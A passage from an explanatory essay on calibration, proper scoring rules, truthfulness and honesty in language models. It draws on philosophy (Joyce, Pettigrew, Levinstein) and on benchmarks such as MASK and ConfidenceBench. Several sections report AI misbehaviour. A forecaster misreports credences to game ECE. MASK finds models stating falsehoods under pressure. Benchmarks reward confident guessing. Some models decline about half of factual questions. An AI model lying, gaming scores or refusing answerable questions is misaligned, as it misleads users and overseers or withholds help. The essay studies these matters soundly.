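| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.0016 | 0.2116 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A has no resolution because it puts every statement in one group, which can't differ from the whole. C's overconfidence adds 0.0016 to its score, but sorting the statements better than B lowers it by 0.0516. If C had given probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 instead of 1 and 0, its score would have improved only slightly, to 0.0384.

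C's win depends on the choice of score. On the logarithmic score, the $-\ln p$ that developers use in training, A's average penalty is 0.69 and B's is 0.33, but C's is infinite because it assigned zero probability to four things that happened. Someone who took C's certainties at face value would bet everything they owned on each of them, including the four that were wrong. For a reader who only wants to know which statements to believe, C is still the most useful of the three.

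### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a model's credence in the station is 0.8 and it reports some number $q$. By its own lights, the Brier penalty it should expect is

$$0.8(1-q)^2+0.2q^2=(q-0.8)^2+0.16,$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.8. A score is strictly proper if this works for every credence, so that reporting one's actual credence always has the best expected result. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

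The absolute difference between reported credence and outcome is not a proper penalty, because a model can lower its expected penalty by reporting a credence it doesn't hold. If its credence is 0.8 and it reports $q$, the expected penalty is $0.8(1-q)+0.2q=0.8-0.6q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1. Training on that score would teach a model to claim certainty whenever its credence was above 0.5.

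A proper scoring rule favors reporting the credence a model has, however the model arrived at it. If a credence of 0.8 came from records of the wrong town, the rule would still favor reporting 0.8.

### Joyce's argument for the probability laws

Credences can be made more accurate on the Brier score whatever the facts are if, and only if, they break the probability laws. James Joyce argues that breaking these laws is therefore irrational. His argument also relies on the premises that more accurate credences are better from a purely epistemic point of view, and that the right measures of accuracy all give this same result.

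Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Suppose someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one white ball. Alice has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. Bob has a credence of 0 in each, which breaks the probability laws because one of the colours is certain to come up. On the Brier score, added up over the colours, Alice gets 0.67 and Bob gets 1, where lower is better. If we score them by absolute difference instead, Alice gets 1.33 and Bob gets 1, so Bob does better whichever ball is drawn. The argument fails unless there is a reason to reject the absolute difference as a measure.

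Joyce's 1998 argument relied on a convexity condition, which says that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Patrick Maher's objection that Joyce's defence of this condition shows only that the halfway set is no less accurate. Maher also proved that the argument fails with this weaker condition.

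In 2009 Joyce argued instead that any credences that obey the probability laws could be the right response to some evidence, such as learning that they match the objective chances. A measure must therefore be wrong if it makes other credences certain to score better than these. This argument rules out the absolute difference, since Alice's credences are right if each ball has an equal chance. Alan Hájek replied that not every credence could match a chance, because people also have credences in mathematical and ethical claims, and it is unclear what the chance of such a claim would be.

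Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that if a person will have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best credence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. In *Consequences of Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew (2023) turn this into a test of accuracy measures. Among people who give the same credence to every claim in a set, the measure must rank highest the person whose credence equals the share of claims that are true. They prove that a continuous measure that adds up the penalties on separate claims passes exactly when it is strictly proper. The absolute difference fails on the urn, because it ranks a credence of 0 in every colour above a credence of 1/3 in each. This defence seems the most convincing of the three, since it assumes so little.

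### Whether calibration has value of its own

Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony went much further than Ramsey. They held that credences aim at matching frequencies, so that calibration itself is the goal. Joyce objected that anyone can reach this goal without effort. A person who gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation is certain to be calibrated, since exactly one of the two is true. If the claim is true, a person who gives it 0.6 and its negation 0.4 is less calibrated but closer to the truth on both.

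In 2016, Richard Pettigrew took a middle position, on which accuracy is the goal but calibration counts towards it. Any set of credences has a corrected version, which replaces each credence with the actual share of truths among the claims that received it. For C, this changes 1 to 0.96 and 0 to 0.04. Pettigrew's axiom makes inaccuracy a weighted sum of two distances, one from the credences to the corrected version and the other from the corrected version to the truth. With the Brier score and equal weights, these distances for C are 0.0016 and 0.0384.

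In *Accuracy Uncomposed*, Levinstein accepts the mathematics but thinks it gets the explanation backwards. Accurate credences do tend to be nearly calibrated, but a theory on which accuracy is all that matters should derive that fact, whereas Pettigrew assumes it. And if calibration is worth having in addition to accuracy, accuracy isn't the only value. Levinstein also objects that whether 0.8 is a calibrated credence in the station depends on what else the model gives 0.8 to, so adding an unrelated opinion about toadstools could change the verdict.

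Williams and Pettigrew reply that their test avoids the problem of unrelated opinions because it compares each credence with a proportion that the set of claims and the facts determine. The test also doesn't compare 0.5/0.5 with 0.6/0.4, so Joyce's objection doesn't apply to it. Yet with their other two assumptions, it picks out the same measures as Pettigrew's stronger axioms.

Levinstein seems right about the order of explanation. C is closer to the truth than B, and C's beliefs would be no better in any respect if they were calibrated but sorted the statements less well. Calibration is still useful to people who can't check a claim themselves, because it lets them read 0.8 as "true four times out of five". That reading depends on which set of claims the frequency is measured over.

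### Averages that hide subgroups

In an example from Levinstein, someone gives a credence of 0.7 to each of many claims about the weather in Bristol, 90% of which are true, and to an equal number about toadstool biology, 50% of which are true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so the credences are perfectly calibrated, but on either subject alone they are off by 0.2. Their Brier score is 0.21. Credences of 0.9 for the weather claims and 0.5 for the toadstool claims would have lowered it to 0.17.

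A model could give 0.8 to all its claims about large cities and small towns when 95% of the first and 65% of the second are true. If it made equal numbers of each, it would be well calibrated overall, but people relying on its claims about small towns would trust them too much. Splitting the claims by size of town would reveal the error, but they could also be split by country, age of the records or topic, and the figures might differ each time. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) notes that defenders of calibration don't claim there is one correct way to decide which claims are relevantly similar. So a calibration figure describes how a model does on a certain collection of claims, and it may not carry over to the next claim a user asks about.

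### Bins

Bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.62 to 50 claims, of which 25 are true, and 0.68 to another 50, of which 40 are true. With ten bins, all 100 claims fall between 0.6 and 0.7. Their average credence is 0.65 and 65 are true, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.12.

Tiny changes in credence can have the opposite effect. If forecaster A's 100 credences of 0.5 move to 0.501 for the true statements and 0.499 for the false ones, they fall in two bins, one all true and the other all false. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, while the Brier score falls only from 0.25 to 0.249. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, give this sensitivity as one reason researchers have developed smoother measures, which change only slightly when credences change slightly.

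### Measures that reward misreporting

ECE can also give a forecaster a reason to report something other than its credence. Gokul and colleagues use an example with three equal blocks of events. In a version with 100 events per block, the forecaster predicts tosses of a fair coin, then events it knows will not happen, then events it knows will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, then 0, then 1. If 56 of the tosses land heads, the first block is off by 0.06 through luck alone, and the ECE over all 300 events is 0.02.

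A strategic forecaster also assigns 0.5 to every toss. It then assigns 0.5 to the first 12 events in the second block, though it knows they won't happen. Exactly half of the events given 0.5 happen (56 of 112), so the ECE drops to 0. The Brier score gets worse, rising from about 0.083 to 0.093.

It would be better to have a measure of calibration on which forecasters always do best by reporting honestly. Such measures exist for forecasts made all at once. Gokul and colleagues prove that none exists for forecasts made one after another, if the measure must also reliably give calibrated forecasts a lower error than miscalibrated ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten coin tosses, then ten events that are certain to happen. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses land tails, and a forecaster who honestly gave heads a probability of 0.5 each time looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster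 also says 0.5 for the ten certain events, exactly half of the 20 predicted events will have happened, and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. This version of the proof assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts. For the general case, they change a miscalibrated record into a calibrated one, one forecast at a time, and show that at some step a forecaster must do better by reporting falsely.

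Measures can come extremely close to rewarding honesty, because a forecaster may have to wait for a very rare run of events to gain from dishonesty. Gokul and colleagues build such a measure by subtracting an allowance for luck from a smooth calibration error and adding a small amount of the Brier score. The impossibility result matters most for systems that forecast a series of events. Developers shouldn't train a language model on a fixed set of questions using calibration error alone, because forecaster A's strategy would satisfy it.

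### Before and after training on human feedback

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known evidence on how training affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training on instructions and human feedback damages this calibration even when accuracy improves. This is roughly what one would expect, because the error in the first stage of training, $-\ln p$, is a proper score for the next token, and the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter. The later stages, as an earlier section explained, push the probability of the best answer towards 1.

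Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they acknowledge they may have missed isolated cases. Most recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often see only the model's text and have to rely on the confidence stated in it.

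### Confidence from token probabilities

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of getting a confidence from a model's probabilities, using 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. One familiar method asks the model whether a statement is true and uses the probability of "True" as its confidence. This method had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34.

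Their own method turns the question round. It compares how probable the statement itself is after a prompt that describes factual statements and after one that describes non-factual statements. If it is three times as probable after the first, the confidence is 0.75, before an adjustment for length. Anything that makes a statement improbable in both cases, such as a rare word, tends to cancel out. This brought the average ECE down to 0.115, but the results by language are more revealing:

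| Language | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.58 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. In Hindi, the method barely separates true statements from false ones, even though its ECE is best there. Its Brier score in Hindi is almost the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so it is close to being forecaster A. Srey and colleagues also conclude that weak discrimination undermines the value of good calibration.

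### Stated confidence in small models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, on which common misconceptions point towards wrong answers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Accuracy varied far more, as the Qwen2.5 family shows:

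| Weights (billions) | Science accuracy | Science ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5 | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7 | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14 | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

The larger models look much better calibrated. Shen attributes this to their accuracy rising towards a level of confidence that was already high. A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 on science, but its AUROC was 0.66. Gemma 3 12B, with 89.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.068, had an AUROC of 0.51.

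Researchers can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards by fitting a curve to questions with known answers. For Gemma 3 1B on science, this reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. The model was right 25.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.52, so its corrected confidence was presumably near 0.25 on almost every question. Shen proves that a correction like this, which keeps confidence levels in the same order, can't change how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. It brings average confidence in line with accuracy but adds no information about particular answers. The right correction also differed between the two sets of questions, so one fitted to science could give misleading confidence levels on TruthfulQA.

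### Stated confidence in larger models

*ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put them to 15 models three times each, and to one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The confidence here is in the chosen answer, so the "uncertainty" part of the Brier score depends on the model's own accuracy. The fourth column below gives the score that each would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time:

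| | Accuracy | Brier | Brier for a constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Opus and Gemini Pro had the same score, but Gemini Pro got more answers right, while Opus's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had given 55% confidence for every answer. Varying their confidence helped the volunteer more than it helped any of the models, though one person is weak evidence for how models compare with people.

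ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated. For the top two, that is weak, since their Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the gap in ECE is no larger than the variation between Gemini Pro's runs. The broader point that accuracy and calibration can come apart is safer. On tasks with mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second most accurate model, and 0.12 for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence, the error was only 0.008.

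Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5, but 82.9% were right. On an easier quiz about charts, it was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 97.9, so anyone who saw only the quiz would think it almost perfectly calibrated. As in Shen's results, confidence barely changed, and calibration depended on how hard the questions were. Claude Fable 5 varied more. On the financial questions, 94.8% of the answers to which it gave 90 or above were right, against an average confidence of 94.5. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the figures were 88.9% and 93.5.

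These are small numbers from a single author at a company. The automatic grader was also known to sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as a date written differently, and each such error makes a model look more overconfident. Across six models in the harder condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

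The choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard questions, on which models at launch had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. A question was eligible only if several leading models got it wrong. Even forecaster B would look overconfident on a test made up of the five false statements B is 90% confident in. The effect should be weaker for later models, whose mistakes overlap less with those used to select the questions. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists a calibration error of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also reports an outside investigation suggesting that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

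A fairer test would use questions of mixed difficulty, chosen without looking at how any model answers them. Researchers could then check whether a model's confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. On *ConfidenceBench*, Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels, and its more confident answers were more often right. Flash-Lite mostly gave confidence levels of either about 25% or more than 80%, and these had little relation to whether its answers were right.

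## Truthful statements and how they are scored

Most people who use a language model never see its credences. They see sentences, which can mislead them even when the credences are good. A speaker's statements may be true, they may match what the speaker believes, their wording may convey the speaker's confidence, and that confidence may match the facts. Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose again that the town has a station and 50,212 inhabitants:

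| Example | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Records of another town have led the model to believe that there is no station. A user wants a brochure that mentions one, so the model writes "The town has a station". | The statement is true | The model doesn't believe it |
| The model believes that the population is exactly 50,000 and states that figure. | The model states what it believes | The statement is false |
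| The model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 claims about stations and writes "90% sure" each time, but only 60 are true. | The words convey its confidence | Its confidence doesn't match the facts |
| The model has a credence of 0.8 in each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, but it writes "certainly" each time. | Its confidence matches the facts | The words convey too much confidence |

A speaker is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it says what it believes. The brochure is truthful about the station without being honest, and the answer of exactly 50,000 is honest but false. Researchers need the right answers to measure truthfulness or calibration. Measuring honesty or conveyed confidence requires knowing what the model believes, and the methods for finding that out are disputed.

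### Question sets with checked answers

TruthfulQA, a 2022 question set built around common misconceptions, was for years the best-known test of truthfulness. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that even larger models reversed the trend.

A model can do better on TruthfulQA just by learning more facts, without becoming any less willing to state things it believes to be false. Some developers nevertheless treated such scores as evidence of honesty. Scale AI, which helped to build a test of honesty, points out that a model with a perfect score might still deceive its users. TruthfulQA also barely tests obscure facts, where errors are common. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, prefer questions about such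 facts, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

Newer tests of factual knowledge count wrong answers and refusals separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows why this matters. Two older models gave answers that matched the facts equally often, but one of them declined far more questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
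|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 40% |

A test that reported only right answers would rank them equal, even though Gemma gave almost twice as many false answers. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b declined 56%.

Yona and colleagues find a similar pattern in published results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answer nearly everything and get many answers wrong. The models that are more reliable when they answer achieve this by declining many questions, including some they would have got right. No model in the comparison answers most of the questions with few errors.

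### Honesty under pressure

A test of honesty compares what a model states with what it believes. Ren and colleagues built MASK to do this, with 1,500 examples, each about a claim whose truth is known. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, and separate prompts ask about the same fact neutrally. For instance, a user might request a press release that falsely tells investors a town has 80,000 inhabitants. If the model writes it but answers "50,000" to the neutral prompts, MASK counts the release as a lie. If the model also answers "80,000" to the neutral prompts, it is inaccurate but honest.

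The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions when the claim is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Some philosophers would require more than this for belief, but it is enough to identify a contradiction. A second language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models' scores may not mean much.

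Among the early-2025 models with a listed rate on MASK, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty are distinct, but it doesn't show that larger models must lie more, since the way developers train a model also affects its score. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty on MASK, while the coding model the report assesses scored about 45%, much like the others tested.

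MASK's main score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive replies count in a model's favour. Suppose that out of 100 examples, one model lies in 20, tells the truth in 20 and evades the other 60, while another lies in 30 and tells the truth in 70. The first scores 80% and the second 70%, even though the first lies in half of its clear answers and the second in only 30%. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed a score that ignores evasions, because evading a question is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. The researchers replied that dropping different examples for different models might make the comparison unfair. Reporting lies, honest answers and evasions separately avoids having to choose between the two scores.

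It is also debatable whether every contradiction is a lie. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something you don't believe in order to make someone else believe it. MASK builds this intention into its scenarios but doesn't check whether the model has it. Some prompts pressure the model to lie to the user directly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists others in which the model continues a draft that contains falsehoods, or produces disinformation on request. In those cases the user may know that the text is false, and the model is closer to a ghostwriter than to someone lying to the user. Other readers, such as investors, would still be misled, so a high rate of compliance is worrying even if it doesn't count as lying.

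A willingness to lie is different from skill at lying. *Lies We Can See* (2026) informally checks this on 12 models that process images as well as text. It compares their MASK honesty scores with how often they won a game in which one player has to deceive the rest. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had high honesty scores and won about as often as the average model. These two results are compatible because bluffing in a game whose rules call for it isn't dishonest in the usual sense.

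MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would miss a model that believed the station had closed but avoided saying so by truthfully describing the town's buses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a later collection, Liars' Bench, whose six scenarios include omissions and irrelevant truths of this kind.

### Confidence in words

Instead of giving a percentage, people usually say "probably" or "I think". To measure whether a model's wording conveys its confidence, researchers estimate two numbers for each claim in a reply. The decisiveness $d_i$ is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone, and another language model normally estimates it. The internal confidence $c_i$ often comes from asking the same question again many times and counting the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. For a reply with $n$ claims, the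 faithful calibration score is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i-c_i|.$$

Suppose that a model replies, "The town has a station, and I think the mayor is Jones." In ten more replies, none contradicts the claim about the station, but six name another mayor, so the model's internal confidence is 1 for the station and 0.4 for Jones. If readers would take the wording to express confidence of 0.95 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.3. The score is 1 minus the average gap, or $1-0.175=0.825$, regardless of who the mayor actually is.

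If researchers average this score over many replies, a model whose internal confidence is nearly always high will score well by always sounding certain. They therefore average over levels of confidence, so that the rare claims made with low confidence count as much as the common confident ones. If they weight all levels from 0 to 1 equally, a model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, and report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

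Even these modest scores may overstate how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A model that sounded half sure of everything would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, though a reader could not learn from its wording which claims to trust. To show that wording follows confidence, one has to check that the wording changes when the confidence does.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. They estimated internal confidence in three ways and got these average scores for two of their seven models:

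| Model | Token probabilities combined with activations | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

They averaged only over the range of confidence that each model used, which makes a constant tone score even higher. If a model's confidence varied evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, always sounding 75% sure would score 0.925. The estimates of confidence also differed for the same text. On a set of very hard questions, QwQ-32B's wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its internal confidence was 0.82 by one method and 0.61 by another. It hedged far too much by the first method and was nearly right by the second. Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason didn't by itself improve the match between wording and confidence. This tempers a more hopeful claim by Yona and colleagues, who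 cite 2025 work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

A model might use words such as "perhaps" consistently, but not as people do. If "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 0.8, a user could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind that phrase on other questions. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had nearly the same average confidence, which makes the confidence easier to predict and the phrases less informative.

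The order of the phrases was more stable than their values. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between sets of questions was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. So the model mainly distinguished hedging from not hedging, and a user can infer little from its choice between "probably" and "I think".

Readers may also interpret the same words differently. One may take "I believe" to mean 0.9 and another 0.6, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities. They also define "faithfulness" differently, as how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the claim was true. A model that names the wrong mayor in all ten samples, and sounds certain each time, scores perfectly on the formula above but badly on theirs.

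The choice of internal signal therefore matters. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) tested a program that added hedges to the answers of a very small model, with half a billion weights. When the hedges were based on token probabilities, right answers were ranked as more confident than wrong ones less often than chance would predict (an AUROC of 0.41, where 0.5 is chance). With repeated sampling, the AUROC was 0.66. The test used a very small model and only 60 facts, so it is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that wording can follow an internal signal and still mislead.

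### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that, whatever first causes models to guess like this, developers keep using tests that reward it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's credence in its best answer is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p$. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is $1/365$. If two models know the same facts, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher on almost any such test.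 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess becomes direct when developers also use a benchmark's questions for training, because the model then learns from the score.

### A penalty that depends on confidence

To discourage guesses below some level of confidence, a test can take points away for wrong answers. Let the penalty be $c$. Answering then has an expected score of

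$$p-(1-p)c,$$

which is above zero when $p>c/(1+c)$. If the test should reward answering only when the model's credence exceeds a threshold $t$, then $c/(1+c)$ must equal $t$, and solving for the penalty gives

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75 it is 3, although the September 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper misprints it as 2. A threshold of 0 brings back the usual scoring. Here is what the model should expect for three answers about the town:

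| Answer | Credence | Expected score, right answers only | Expected score, threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a station | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It has a bus depot | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The mayor is Jones | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.6 |

With the penalty, the model does best by answering only the question about the station.

Under the same rule, a penalty of 1 would give the two models from *KGHaluBench* 8.8 points (Llama) and −19.9 points (Gemma) per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, both would score far below a model that never answered. That comparison would be unfair because the questions didn't state the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does are each suited to some purposes, and their ranking depends on a penalty they weren't given.

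A single threshold reveals little about a model's credence, since 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same decision at 0.75. Asking the same question at many thresholds reveals more. Suppose that a model answers at every threshold below $q$ and stays silent above it, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the test multiplies each score by $1-t$, so that the huge penalties near $t=1$ don't swamp the rest, the total over all thresholds is

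$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[y-(y-q)^2\big].$$

The term $(y-q)^2$ is the Brier penalty for reporting a credence of $q$. Since the Brier score is proper, a model facing all these thresholds does best if it stops answering once the threshold reaches its actual credence. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its credence.

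Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, once used in the American SAT, but their adoption has been limited. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four other popular benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also gave no credit for declining to answer.

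Specialised tests such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) have gone further by scoring a wrong guess below a refusal. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding such tests will be enough while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so at least one large laboratory knows the argument well. It is hard to tell from outside whether laboratories use threshold scoring in training, and the public model reports in the previous section didn't even include calibration results.

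### Whether a hedged false guess is truthful

Suppose a model replies, "I think the mayor is Jones, but I'm not sure." Its internal confidence that the mayor is Jones is 0.4, and its wording conveys about that level of confidence, but the mayor is someone else.

On one view the reply isn't truthful, because a truthful reply has to be true. The user asked who the mayor was, and the only name in the reply is wrong. The hedge describes the speaker's state of mind and doesn't make the claim about the town true. If hedging were enough, a model with no information about the town could answer every question about it truthfully by labeling each answer a guess. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which might express its uncertainty perfectly but would be useless.

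Yona and colleagues take a more lenient view of errors like the one about Jones. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so they treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as only a hypothesis for the user to consider. Their main argument is that a model that declines questions to avoid errors also withholds many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and was about as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones as models in published studies (an AUROC of 0.71). To reduce its errors to 5% by declining questions, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A model that hedges can give those answers with a warning, as a good doctor tells a patient whether something is a diagnosis or a suspicion.

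Yona and colleagues accept that hedging everything equally would be worthless, and require each answer's hedge to match the model's confidence in it. This partly addresses the worry about a model that guesses at everything, since all its replies would be very weakly worded and a user would soon ignore them. Another objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole reply.

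Neither side should accept that conveying one's confidence accurately is enough for truthfulness. A model that names Jones in every sample and states flatly that he is the mayor conveys its confidence perfectly, but its statement is false. Yona and colleagues still count this as a hallucination, though an honest mistake. Under their definition, an error that comes with a warning is not a hallucination, but it is still false.

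Whether a reply is false also depends on what it asserts. "There is a 40% chance that it's Jones" makes no claim about who the mayor is, so it isn't false if the mayor is someone else. "It's Jones, I think" does seem to make a tentative claim, which in that case is false. For both replies, it is clearer to record separately that the name was wrong and that the confidence was well conveyed than to use one word for both. The Brier score gives credit for the doubt without counting the guess as true. The penalty at 40% confidence is 0.36 if the name is right and 0.16 if it is wrong, compared with 1 for a wrong name given with certainty. A test with a confidence threshold of 0.75 would favour not answering. This spares the user a wrong name but, if the model is well calibrated, also withholds the right one four times in ten.

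## Whether knowledge can be partial or inexact

A model can know that a town has a station without knowing who its mayor is. Nobody disputes that knowledge can be partial in this way, because a gap in what someone knows doesn't make the rest false. Philosophers disagree about whether slightly wrong answers, or credences well short of certainty, can be knowledge. If neither can, then much of what models and people rely on when they estimate things isn't knowledge.

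For slightly wrong answers, the argument is short:

1. People can know only what is true.
2. It isn't true that the town has 50,000 inhabitants, since it has 50,212.
3. So nobody knows that the town has 50,000 inhabitants.

Nearly all philosophers who write about knowledge accept the first premise, factivity. Bricker (2021) rejects it in *Knowing Falsely*, partly because the argument applies so widely. People constantly round times, temperatures and distances, so strict factivity seems to imply that a great deal of what we call everyday knowledge isn't knowledge.

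### Whether Drew knows the length

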